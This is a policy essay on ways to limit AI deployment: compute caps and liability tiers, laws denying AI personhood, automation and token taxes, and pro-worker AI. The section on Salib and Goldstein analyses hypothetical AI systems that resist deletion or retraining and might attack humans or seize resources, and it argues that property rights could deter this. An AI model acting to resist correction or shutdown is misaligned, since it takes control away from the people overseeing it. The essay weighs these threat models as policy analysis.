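It is hard for a state to prove that its weapons fire only with human approval. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after the inspectors leave. Records of human approvals are easy to forge. Nuclear command procedures are also among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so China and the United States are unlikely to let each other watch a launch drill.

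People have more ways to check compliance within one country than between countries. Legislators with security clearance can demand test results, auditors can inspect contracts, and a soldier can report that her unit has stopped asking for approval. Rules about staffing are easier to verify than rules about judgment. If a law requires armed police vehicles to have a human crew, anyone who sees one driving without a crew can tell that the police have broken the law. It is harder to verify that a judge reached her own verdict, because a signed ruling looks the same whether she wrote it or accepted a machine's draft.

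## Limiting what AI systems may be, own and do on their own account

Some people would limit AI systems themselves rather than how particular offices use them, because such limits are easier to check. An inspector can count the chips in a data center and look up whose name is on a bank account, but can't see whether a judge reached her own verdict. A benefits office could then use AI for any task, because the law would keep out systems that could take over the whole office, or would stop systems from keeping what they earned.

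### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that large-scale replacement of people takes three properties together. Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines them as follows:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots have it.
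- Generality is a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody trained the system for, and an ability to learn new ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, had it.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it within its one field.

People combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so an employer can give a new caseworker a job description and let her work on her own. A system that lacks one of these still needs people. AlphaFold needs biologists to decide which proteins matter, and a highly intelligent system that only answers questions needs somebody to act on the answers. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and wants companies to build many more of them. He would bar systems that are strong in all three, at least until people know how to control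 them.

He doubts that people could stay in charge of a system far more capable than themselves, and compares them to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern would have no real influence because it couldn't follow what the company was doing or correct it.

Autonomy was the slowest of the three to arrive, which Aguirre explains by the way errors compound over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task only about half the time. Small gains in reliability therefore make a system much more autonomous.

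The argument's weakness is that narrow systems could also replace workers, alone or in combination. One program could read a claimant's documents, another could calculate the payment and a third could write the letter. Together they could do most of a caseworker's work. Driverless trucks could put millions of drivers out of work even if they could do nothing else. Aguirre's condition applies better to replacing people everywhere at once than to replacing them in one trade after another, and he accepts that Tool AI would still be highly disruptive.

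The three properties are also hard to keep separate. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by feeding its answers back to it as instructions. Aguirre admits that a very general and intelligent system may be hard to keep passive. He also counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so, and by that test few of the best chatbots would count as passive for long.

### Caps on computation, and tiers of liability

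Aguirre would back up these definitions with two caps on computation, which is easier to measure than intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. No system could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, and none could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training total would include computation done by any other AI system that produced the training data, so a company couldn't get around the cap by using a huge model to train a small one. The first cap applies to building AI, and the second is a deployment limit because it restricts how fast a finished system may run.

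Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, and that a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. Running at the second cap, o3 would also have needed 10 to 100 seconds.

A few companies could enforce the caps, since one firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips. The chips could contain a lock that stops them computing unless a "governor" keeps renewing their license. Aguirre suggests that several governors might have to sign each renewal. He concedes that within one country the scheme looks much like nationalizing computation. If a government were the only governor, it could switch off any company that displeased it, so the choice of governors would matter as much as the caps.

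Below the caps, a system's obligations would depend on how many of the three properties it has:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
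| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, with a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Over either cap | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap | Banned |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Since regulators would need years to set up these tiers, Aguirre wants legislatures to change liability law first. The developers and operators of a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if nobody had been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. He expects most companies to do so.

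These tools do more to prevent disasters than to keep AI from replacing people. The running cap applies to each connected system, so a ministry could presumably run 10,000 separate digital caseworkers, each far below the cap. Aguirre himself says that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AI from disrupting society. Strict liability requires a victim with a claim for damages. A caseworker who loses her job to a system that works perfectly has no such claim, and neither does a public that can no longer halt the ministry by striking.

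### Whether the systems of 2026 are past the line

Aguirre puts GPT-4 in tier 1 because it is strong only in generality. He lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and since it is also general, it would probably have been in tier 2. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which looks like strong autonomy by his definition. If so, the leading models of 2026 belong in tier 3, and their developers should have had a safety plan approved before training them.

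Aguirre also sets a higher threshold, which he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence), for a system that performs essentially every cognitive task at least as well as top human experts. Today's models fall short of that because they do worse on work that calls for judgment and fail at many research tasks. So the best systems have probably passed the point where he wants strict control, but not the point where he thinks they could replace everyone.

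The cap on training is harder to check because the leading companies mostly keep their compute totals secret. The limit Aguirre proposed in March 2025, 10²⁷ FLOP, was more than any developer had used at the time, but outsiders can't reliably tell whether one of these companies has since exceeded it. His plan would require these companies to report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fixed cap also gets weaker each year as programmers learn to do more with the same computation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, the cap would have to fall about tenfold every two and a half years to block the same abilities. He expects caps to gain time but eventually become less useful.

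If existing systems exceed the limit, regulators would have to either withdraw products that offices and hospitals rely on or apply the rule only to new systems. Aguirre warns that a capability is extremely hard to roll back once it has spread.

### Property without an owner

Another limit would leave AI capabilities unrestricted but bar AI systems from owning anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the current legal position, in which an AI system has no legal rights or duties. It is property, and whatever it earns belongs to its owner. American law lets software agree to a contract, but the contract binds the person or company that uses the software.

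Suppose the law changed and a bookkeeping system could work for itself. It earns $100,000 a year, spends $60,000 on computing power, and uses the other $40,000 to run more copies of itself, which earn and reinvest at the same rate. After ten years there would be about 165 copies. In practice, the copies would push down the price of bookkeeping long before then, but this would also lower the pay of human bookkeepers, who have to cover living costs such as food.

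Rich people can save and reinvest too, but they spend some of the money, they can go to prison, and when they die their heirs and the tax office divide what is left. A company's profits belong to its shareholders, most of whom are people or hold shares on people's behalf. A charitable foundation has no owner, but it has human trustees. The self-employed bookkeeping system would have no heirs, shareholders or trustees. Its wealth could keep growing for as long as it found customers, and nobody would be entitled to spend the money on human purposes.

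### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled this out by denying AI systems legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI and these other things from its legal definition of a person. Utah's House Bill 249, which became law in 2024, forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water.

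As these lists suggest, the legislators were thinking at least as much about nature as about software. Campaigners in several countries had won legal rights for rivers, and some in Utah wanted them for the Great Salt Lake. The laws are short and, for AI, mostly confirm that it has no legal personhood. They mainly stop courts and agencies from granting personhood bit by bit, so that any change has to go through the legislature.

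Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood and marriage. It would also bar them from owning real estate, intellectual property or financial accounts, and whatever they produced would belong to the people or organizations responsible for them. They would not be allowed to serve as a company's director, officer or manager, which would rule out a seat like the one the AI system SKAI has on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm their systems do.

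The ban on managing companies matters because a company can own property even if an AI system can't. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that American company law might let a person set up a company, commit it in writing to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the program in control. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A state that bans AI managers rules out this arrangement for its own companies, though an AI-run company formed elsewhere might still do business there.

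None of these laws would affect an owner who stays on and follows the system's advice. For example, a widow who inherits a chain of pharmacies might approve every purchase, price and dismissal that the system recommends. She would own the business and could spend the profits, but the decisions would come from the system, and a rule about legal title can't change that.

### The argument for giving AI systems rights

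Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think such bans would make people less safe. They want to give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. Their argument concerns systems that have goals at odds with people's, can plan strategically, and are strong enough that they might win a fight with people but couldn't be sure of it. It doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

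Under current law, a company has every reason to shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals only partly match the company's. A model whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. The system can't pursue its goals if it is deleted, so it has reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the company. Threatening to punish the system wouldn't help, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

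Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can either attack, which means trying to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. The middle column of the table shows what each side gets under current law, and the right-hand column shows what each gets if enforceable trade is also possible.

| What happens | Without rights (AIs / humans) | With rights and repeated trade (AIs / humans) |
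|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If AI systems have no rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking too yields a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, a surprise attack yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither did.

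One might start with a more modest right, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans would still make the systems work for them but would treat them better. In one version of the game, the AIs then get 1,500 for obeying and the humans keep 3,500. Both do better than if they changed course, since the AIs would get 1,000 from rebelling and the humans 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone. But the two shares come out of the 5,000 that humans would get from an unopposed attack. If that total were 3,999, no division could give the AIs more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein add that the AIs would have little reason to trust a promise of better treatment, because humans would have to give something up every day to keep it.

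Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. If neither side could enforce the deal, each would do best to take what it was owed and give nothing back. A court that enforces deals removes that temptation, and each side then gains 3 from every exchange. An attack could win one side 5,000, but only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001.

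Thousands of small contracts can keep people and AI systems from attacking each other because a court can enforce each one. A single contract not to attack wouldn't work, since no court could punish the winner of a war. AI systems would also need property rights, so that others couldn't simply take what they had earned, and the right to sue, so that people couldn't bargain by threatening to destroy them.

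There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

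### What the result depends on

The first assumption is that both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before trade becomes the better choice. With their numbers, that is true only if the players are very patient, discounting each exchange by less than 0.06% relative to the one before. At a discount of 0.1%, even endless trade is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an unopposed attack.

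A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If an AI system trades once a day and expects a better system to take its customers after two years, it can expect about 730 exchanges, worth 2,190 in total. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and larger gains per exchange would solve the problem. Their model therefore shows only that trade can keep the peace, not that it would.

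The prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 no matter how rich the two sides become. If trade doubled the wealth a winner could seize, trade would have to continue for longer to be worth more than an attack.

Trust matters even if all the numbers are favorable. In the right-hand column of the table, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. So the game has two stable outcomes, war and trade, and trade requires each side to believe that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AI systems rights would help by showing what humans intend.

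The argument's most important assumption for human relevance is that people will keep having something to sell. Land and other resources would be enough for a while, but in the long run the argument depends on human labor being worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, and an accountant who needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the slower accountant because she can earn $500 from half an hour of legal work. Similarly, an AI system might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce computing power for something more valuable.

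This works only if the AI system is short of something people don't need themselves. People don't need computer chips to survive, so a system short of chips could gain by hiring people. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. A person can have a comparative advantage in maintaining a server and still go hungry if the work is worth only two dollars a day to an AI system.

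### Peace and human influence

One objection to these rights is that AI systems could use the wealth they gain to take power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make things worse only in a fairly narrow case, where a moderately strong system uses them to become so strong that it no longer fears a fight with humans or gains from trading with them. A weak system would stay under control with or without rights, and an all-powerful one wouldn't need them. Salib and Goldstein think war with the systems in between is almost certain without rights, so granting rights could at worst delay it.

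That reply depends on the first version of the game being a prisoner's dilemma. If such systems would mostly leave people alone anyway, rights would add less safety, and the systems would still grow richer. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other starting points are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case.

People can lose influence even if peace holds. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. Now suppose that the AI systems have used their property rights to grow stronger and have a 90% chance of winning. They can expect 72% from a war, and humans 8%. Both sides would still do better with a deal that leaves humans 10% of all resources,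 but people's fall to that share could be the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that a tenth of a vastly richer economy could be worth more than all of today's economy. That addresses concerns about people's living standards but not about their influence.

Their proposal includes some protections. They would deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves and to keep secrets, so the bookkeeping system above couldn't legally use its savings to make many copies of itself. They see no clear safety reason to give AI systems the vote. A system that owns property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law. Governments could also tax AI systems without ruining them, as they already do with foreign companies, which can't vote either.

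However, rights prevent war only if the AI systems expect to keep them. If a parliament could easily take back AI property whenever people felt they were losing influence, the systems would have a reason to attack first. The rights therefore work best when people can't revoke them, but deployment limits are meant to prevent that kind of lasting loss of control. The dispute depends partly on which danger seems greater. Someone who expects hostile AI systems of roughly human strength has reason to want them to own things, while someone who expects obedient systems and a slow loss of human influence has reason to support Ohio's bill. Aguirre would avoid the choice by not building systems that could fight or bargain, and Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on such systems might be wise if it were feasible.

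### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as powerful actors without giving them any rights. It counts these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and does not imply that they are conscious or legal persons.

They argue that lawmakers keep mistaking AI for something familiar. Lawmakers who regard it as a product require testing before sale, and those who regard it as a platform give users the right to get information and to complain. Each approach catches some problems, but neither measures how much power a system has gained over everyone at once. At a benefits office, regulators might check under product rules whether the system works, and under data protection rules whether an individual claimant can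 contest her decision. The system could pass both checks while every office in the country comes to depend on it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead map how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. A system that decides claims has authoritative power. If the ministry learns about its claimants only through the system's reports, the system also gains epistemic power, which concerns what people know. Requiring an official to sign each decision would restrain only the system's authoritative power. They propose checks and balances modeled on a federal constitution, with power spread over several centers so that no actor gains too much. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because it needs institutions that can already share power.

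The map is useful for finding power that a personhood law would miss, such as that of the system that runs the widow's pharmacies. It is less clear how the other actors could check an AI system directly. Voters can remove a government and courts can fine a company, but a system with no property can't pay a fine, so any check has to go through the people who own, supply or use it. Calling the system an actor could even help them avoid blame. For example, a minister could blame the system for stopping a family's payments. Albania prevented that by making its prime minister responsible for Diella, and Ohio's bill would similarly hold owners and users responsible.

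## Changing the price of automation instead of forbidding it

A government can slow automation by making machines more expensive or workers cheaper and letting every employer choose, without deciding what AI systems may do or own. New York's LOADinG Act instead protects nearly every task that public employees already do, even opening the mail. Under a tax on automation, a benefits office could still give its mail to a machine if that saved a lot of money, and would keep people on tasks where a machine saved little. The tax would slow automation, and the state would collect money whenever an office automated anyway.

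But a tax distinguishes between tasks only by how much money a machine saves. Telling a patient that she is dying might be one of the cheapest parts of a nurse's job to automate, so people who want a person to do it for the sake of dignity would still need a law.

### How the tax code treats workers and machines

American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on top of most wages, and workers pay the same rate out of their wages. Machines carry no payroll tax, and a company can usually deduct the whole price of a machine from its taxable profit in the year it buys it. If a company that pays 21% tax on its profits buys a $100,000 machine, it saves $21,000 in tax in the first year, whereas it would save $2,100 a year if it had to spread the deduction over ten years. The government has in effect paid 21% of the price and will take 21% of what the machine earns, so the company pays no net profit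 tax on a machine that only breaks even.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the effective tax rates that such rules produce. They estimated a rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on labor. For software and equipment, they found that the rate fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms, and they attributed about half of the decline to more generous write-offs.

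The rates on machines have probably fallen further, because a 2025 law restored the full immediate write-off for equipment (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025). *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that goes to tax over its lifetime. For corporations, the share is 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software. If a company borrows to pay for software, the rate is minus 23.3%, a subsidy, because the company also deducts the interest. Spending on firm-specific staff skills has the same 1.8% rate as software, so the tax code doesn't favor software over training as such. The difference comes later, when the government taxes the trained worker's wages.

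Adam Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the tax code does not favor machines. Employers also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so he sees the immediate write-off for machines as equal treatment. The employer's payroll tax applies to wages and not to machines, but economists generally think workers bear it through lower pay. He puts the top federal rate at 40.8% on wages and roughly 40% on corporate profits, including the tax shareholders pay.

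The low and high figures for capital can both be right because an investment that just breaks even bears almost no tax, while a very profitable one bears a good deal. Michel is also right that a company can deduct a salary and an AI subscription in the same way. But the tax on wages still matters if workers bear it, because people who keep less of their pay have less reason to take a job.

Bill Gates, who wants to tax automation, expects income tax revenue to fall as fewer people work. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could instead add as much as $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be smaller if more of the new income went to owners of capital, because the top federal rate is 37% on labor income and 21% on corporate income (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*,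 2026). Automation also may not have reduced labor's share of income much so far. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, finds that the share labor has lost has gone mainly to housing and self-employment.

### Token taxes and robot taxes

Gates first proposed a robot tax in 2017. In August 2026, along with reserving some jobs for people, he proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the short pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Suppliers often bill by the token, so a government could collect a token tax through their bills, much like a sales tax. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates thinks the tax would slow the move away from human labor "a little" and help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He would exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper.

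A token tax would have trouble sparing uses of AI that don't replace workers. A token count doesn't show whether the tokens were used to tutor a child or to run a program that replaced a caseworker. An exemption for hospitals would also cover a hospital that replaced its nurses with AI. Taxing replacement directly would require proof that a particular system replaced a particular worker, and a new company that never hired anyone would escape the tax.

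Similar ideas have spread beyond Gates. Michel lists former presidential candidate Andrew Yang as a supporter of a tax on computing power, and Bunn and Muresianu (2026) report that billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have joined the debate over such taxes. Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI* criticizes a report by Senate Democrats that proposes spending the revenue from such a tax on workers harmed by AI. The article argues that workers whom the tax kept from using AI would have no AI skills to offer a later employer who wanted them.

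The AI companies' own proposals in 2026 focused more on sharing the gains from automation than on slowing it. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an economic policy framework in June that proposed a form of wage insurance and a capital account for every American. OpenAI described a public wealth fund in a white paper but did not endorse specific proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a token tax of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from their models in a May 2025 interview.

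Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes Gates's tax, though he says he favors taxes in general. In Pringle (2026), *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, he accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs but predicts that it will create more jobs than it destroys, because more productive companies have more money to invest and hire people in order to grow. This has often been true, but growth creates jobs only if the extra work still needs people. Nvidia would lose sales if a tax reduced the use of AI.

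The economist Robert Seamans objected more narrowly in 2017 that a robot tax would reduce hiring and slow wage growth where robots help workers instead of replacing them. Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. That is a reason to accept some economic cost, but not to tax robots that help people work.

### How large the tax would have to be

Suppose a company pays a worker $60,000 a year plus 7.65% payroll tax, $64,590 in all, and an AI system can do the same job for $50,000. Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would not save the job, since the worker would still cost $10,000 more than the system. Abolishing the tax would save the job only if the system cost between $60,000 and $64,590.

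To remove the whole saving, the government would have to add $14,590 to the price of the AI system, a tax of 29.18%. The table shows what happens if the system then gets cheaper while the wage stays the same. The last column keeps the tax at that rate.

| Yearly price of the AI system | Tax that removes the saving | As a share of the AI price | Cost of the system if the rate stays at 29.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
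| $50,000 | $14,590 | 29% | $64,590 |
| $25,000 | $39,590 | 158% | $32,295 |
| $12,500 | $52,090 | 417% | $16,148 |

Once the price of AI has halved, the company can pay the tax and still save $32,295 a year by replacing the worker. A fixed-rate tax therefore delays automation but doesn't prevent it. If the price halved every year, a rate of 158% from the start would protect the job for one year, and 417% would protect it for two. Rates that high would also stop people from using AI for work that nobody did before. The government could keep raising the rate to cover the growing gap between the price of AI and the cost of a worker, but it would need to know what a worker would cost in every job, and the tax would amount to a ban.

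A tax of a fixed number of cents per token would do slightly better. If suppliers halved the price per token, the company would still owe $14,590 in tax, and the system would cost $39,590. If the system instead needed half as many tokens for the job, the tax would halve too, and the cost would again be $32,295. The company would replace the worker in either case.

The tax also can't both save this job and raise money from it. If the worker stays, the government collects no token tax. If the price halves and she loses her job, it collects $7,295, less than the $9,180 in payroll tax that she and her employer paid. Tax on the company's higher profits would make up some of the difference. A 3% tax on the $50,000 system would raise $1,500 and leave the company's decision unchanged.

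The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that no tax aimed only at AI is likely to raise enough money to change the path of the national debt, and favors taxing capital income more effectively. A tax on profits raises more when cheap AI makes companies richer, but it does little to keep people in work.

### What optimal-tax theory recommends

Economists who study optimal taxation look for the taxes that achieve a goal, such as helping poorer people, with the least harm to the economy. They usually advise against taxing the goods businesses use to make other goods. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes available shouldn't use such taxes, even to redistribute income. Robots are among these goods, so the case for a robot tax depends on what the other taxes can't do.

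In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles divide workers into routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. Cheaper robots widen the pay gap between them. An income tax can narrow it, but if the tax is too high, higher earners work less. A robot tax keeps routine wages higher, which narrows the gap before income tax, but it also makes production less efficient.

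The tax is temporary because people already in routine jobs can't switch, while young people can choose non-routine work from the start. Once the last workers who couldn't switch have retired, the tax no longer helps anyone, and the best rate is zero. Gates similarly suggests temporary protection for people too late in their careers to change jobs.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), derive a formula for taxing a technology based on how it changes wages at different income levels. Applied to American evidence on industrial robots, the formula gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax is small partly because the income tax already does most of the redistribution, so the robot tax only has to add what the income tax can't do well. On the $50,000 AI system, a 3.7% tax would be $1,850, far less than the $14,590 that would save the job.

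Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo aim instead to raise employment. Suppose a company pays a worker $100 to do a task, and the worker keeps $70 after tax but would do it for as little as $60. A machine can do the task for $99, nearly all of which goes on real resources such as chips and electricity. The company saves $1 by switching. But if the worker finds no other job, society has used nearly $99 of resources to save him effort he valued at $60.

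Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer to tax labor at 18.22% and capital at 26.65%, which they estimate would raise employment by about 4%. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption. If the government can't change those taxes, they recommend an automation tax of 10.15%, so that companies automate a task only if it cuts their costs by more than that. Employment would then rise by 1.14%. The tax is meant to stop only automation that saves little, so the company would still install the $50,000 system, which cuts costs by almost 23%.

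Some of these results would change if AI could replace most workers. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the tax ends because young people can move into work that robots can't do. If there were no such work, every new generation would be as unable to switch as the older routine workers, and the reason for the tax would remain. The main gap would then be between people who own machines and people who don't, which a tax on capital would address more directly.

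Costinot and Werning's figures are for industrial robots, which mostly replaced factory workers. AI that replaced well-paid lawyers and programmers might narrow the wage gap at first, so the same formula could give an even smaller tax, or a subsidy. Both models also work only if most people have earnings, because much of the redistribution in them happens through the income tax.

Both models score a policy by how much people consume and how much they have to work, and neither includes political power. A country where machines did everything and everyone lived well on state payments could score very highly, even if its people had no influence over the state. Someone who worries about people losing that influence has a reason to want a higher or longer-lasting tax, but she can't use the models to work out how much higher or longer.

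### Steering AI toward tools that need skilled workers

A government can also try to change which AI tools companies build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills more valuable by extending what they can do. To illustrate the distinction, they imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation that employed 161,000 Americans in 2024 at a median wage of $79,000.

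The first tool uses cameras and sensors on a helmet to guide an untrained person through each repair, so the airline can hire anyone who can follow directions. The second works from a trained mechanic's photographs and notes. It suggests which tests to run, does the paperwork and creates practice cases for her. Both tools could keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

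Acemoglu and colleagues think companies choose too many tools of the first kind. Suppose skilled workers help a company earn $10 million, of which they receive $4 million and shareholders $6 million. Automation that made the company less productive might cut the total to $9.5 million and the workers' pay to $2.5 million. Shareholders would still gain $1 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They add that managers in conflict with a union may avoid tools that make its members more essential. If so, the bargaining power that supporters of deployment limits want to protect gives employers a reason to automate.

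Their remedies include equalizing the taxes on labor and machines, stronger competition policy, and a greater say for workers. They also want the government to use its power as a buyer. Public insurance programs paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so these programs could reward tools that help nurses do more. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade.

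The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition contradictory. Expertise is paid well partly because it is scarce, and a tool that helps more people do expert work makes it less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore say that such tools have mixed effects on workers, and count only tools that create new tasks as clearly pro-worker. Gans replies that, by that standard, universal education would have mixed effects too, since it reduced the pay advantage of people who could already read.

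The paper partly answers this by saying that technologies outside its definition can still be good for society. Universal education could therefore lower some people's pay and still be worth having. But this makes "pro-worker" a poor guide to what a government should fund.

Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will help. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let less-trained people do the job. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service.

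Gans wants to know what the market gets wrong before the government intervenes. The shareholders' gain in the example above is a valid answer, but he is right that many of the paper's nine policies have little to do with that gain. Hiring more AI experts in government would not stop a manager from replacing skilled staff to cut pay. Looser licensing would let nurses take over some of doctors' work, and most doctors would probably not consider that pro-worker.

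The largest uncertainty is how good the machines will get. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a replacement has to be almost flawless, while a collaborator can be useful without being perfect, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. In February 2026 they doubted that AI would soon be able to outperform people at most work. If they are wrong, an AI that assists a mechanic could become able to replace her after a software update.

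### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

The Brookings report sorts policies on AI and work into four types:

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the replacement of workers | Required human judgment; impact assessments before an employer automates |
| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | Equal taxes on labor and machines; public purchasing of pro-worker tools |
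| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment insurance; a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the gains | A shorter working week; public wealth funds |

A token tax doesn't fit neatly into one type. Brookings wants brakes to slow the replacement of workers without discouraging AI use in general, but a token tax makes every use more expensive. If the rate is fixed and AI gets cheaper, the tax will also stop working as a brake and will mainly help pay for buffers. Several New York bills are more targeted. They would tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies. Brookings counts these bills as early steers.

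The limits on AI that American states have adopted protect few jobs. Brookings notes that laws requiring human judgment mostly cover sensitive decisions, such as those on public benefits or parole, which relatively few people ever made. Most people who could lose their work to AI, such as the worker in the $60,000 job, don't make such decisions.

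## Leaving deployment open and protecting people by other means

Automation taxes and subsidies still let the government influence which work machines take over. Opponents of special limits would let employers automate whatever ordinary law allows and protect people through income, ownership and competition instead.

### The case against special limits

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, an August 2026 essay, attacks the "pro-worker" AI that Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage. ITIF argues that much economic growth comes from doing old tasks with less labor. A robot that installs cables fails the pro-worker test because it replaces electricians at that task. But society still gets the cables installed, and the electricians can do other work as well.

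Most of the new jobs come from people spending the money that technology saves them. Axios' *Why it's dangerous to fear the robot revolution* describes a study co-written by Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, which found that technology always destroys more jobs directly than it creates. Employment recovers because the people still in work are richer and buy more. If driverless taxis save a family $500 a year, the family can spend it on restaurant meals or physiotherapy, and those businesses hire.

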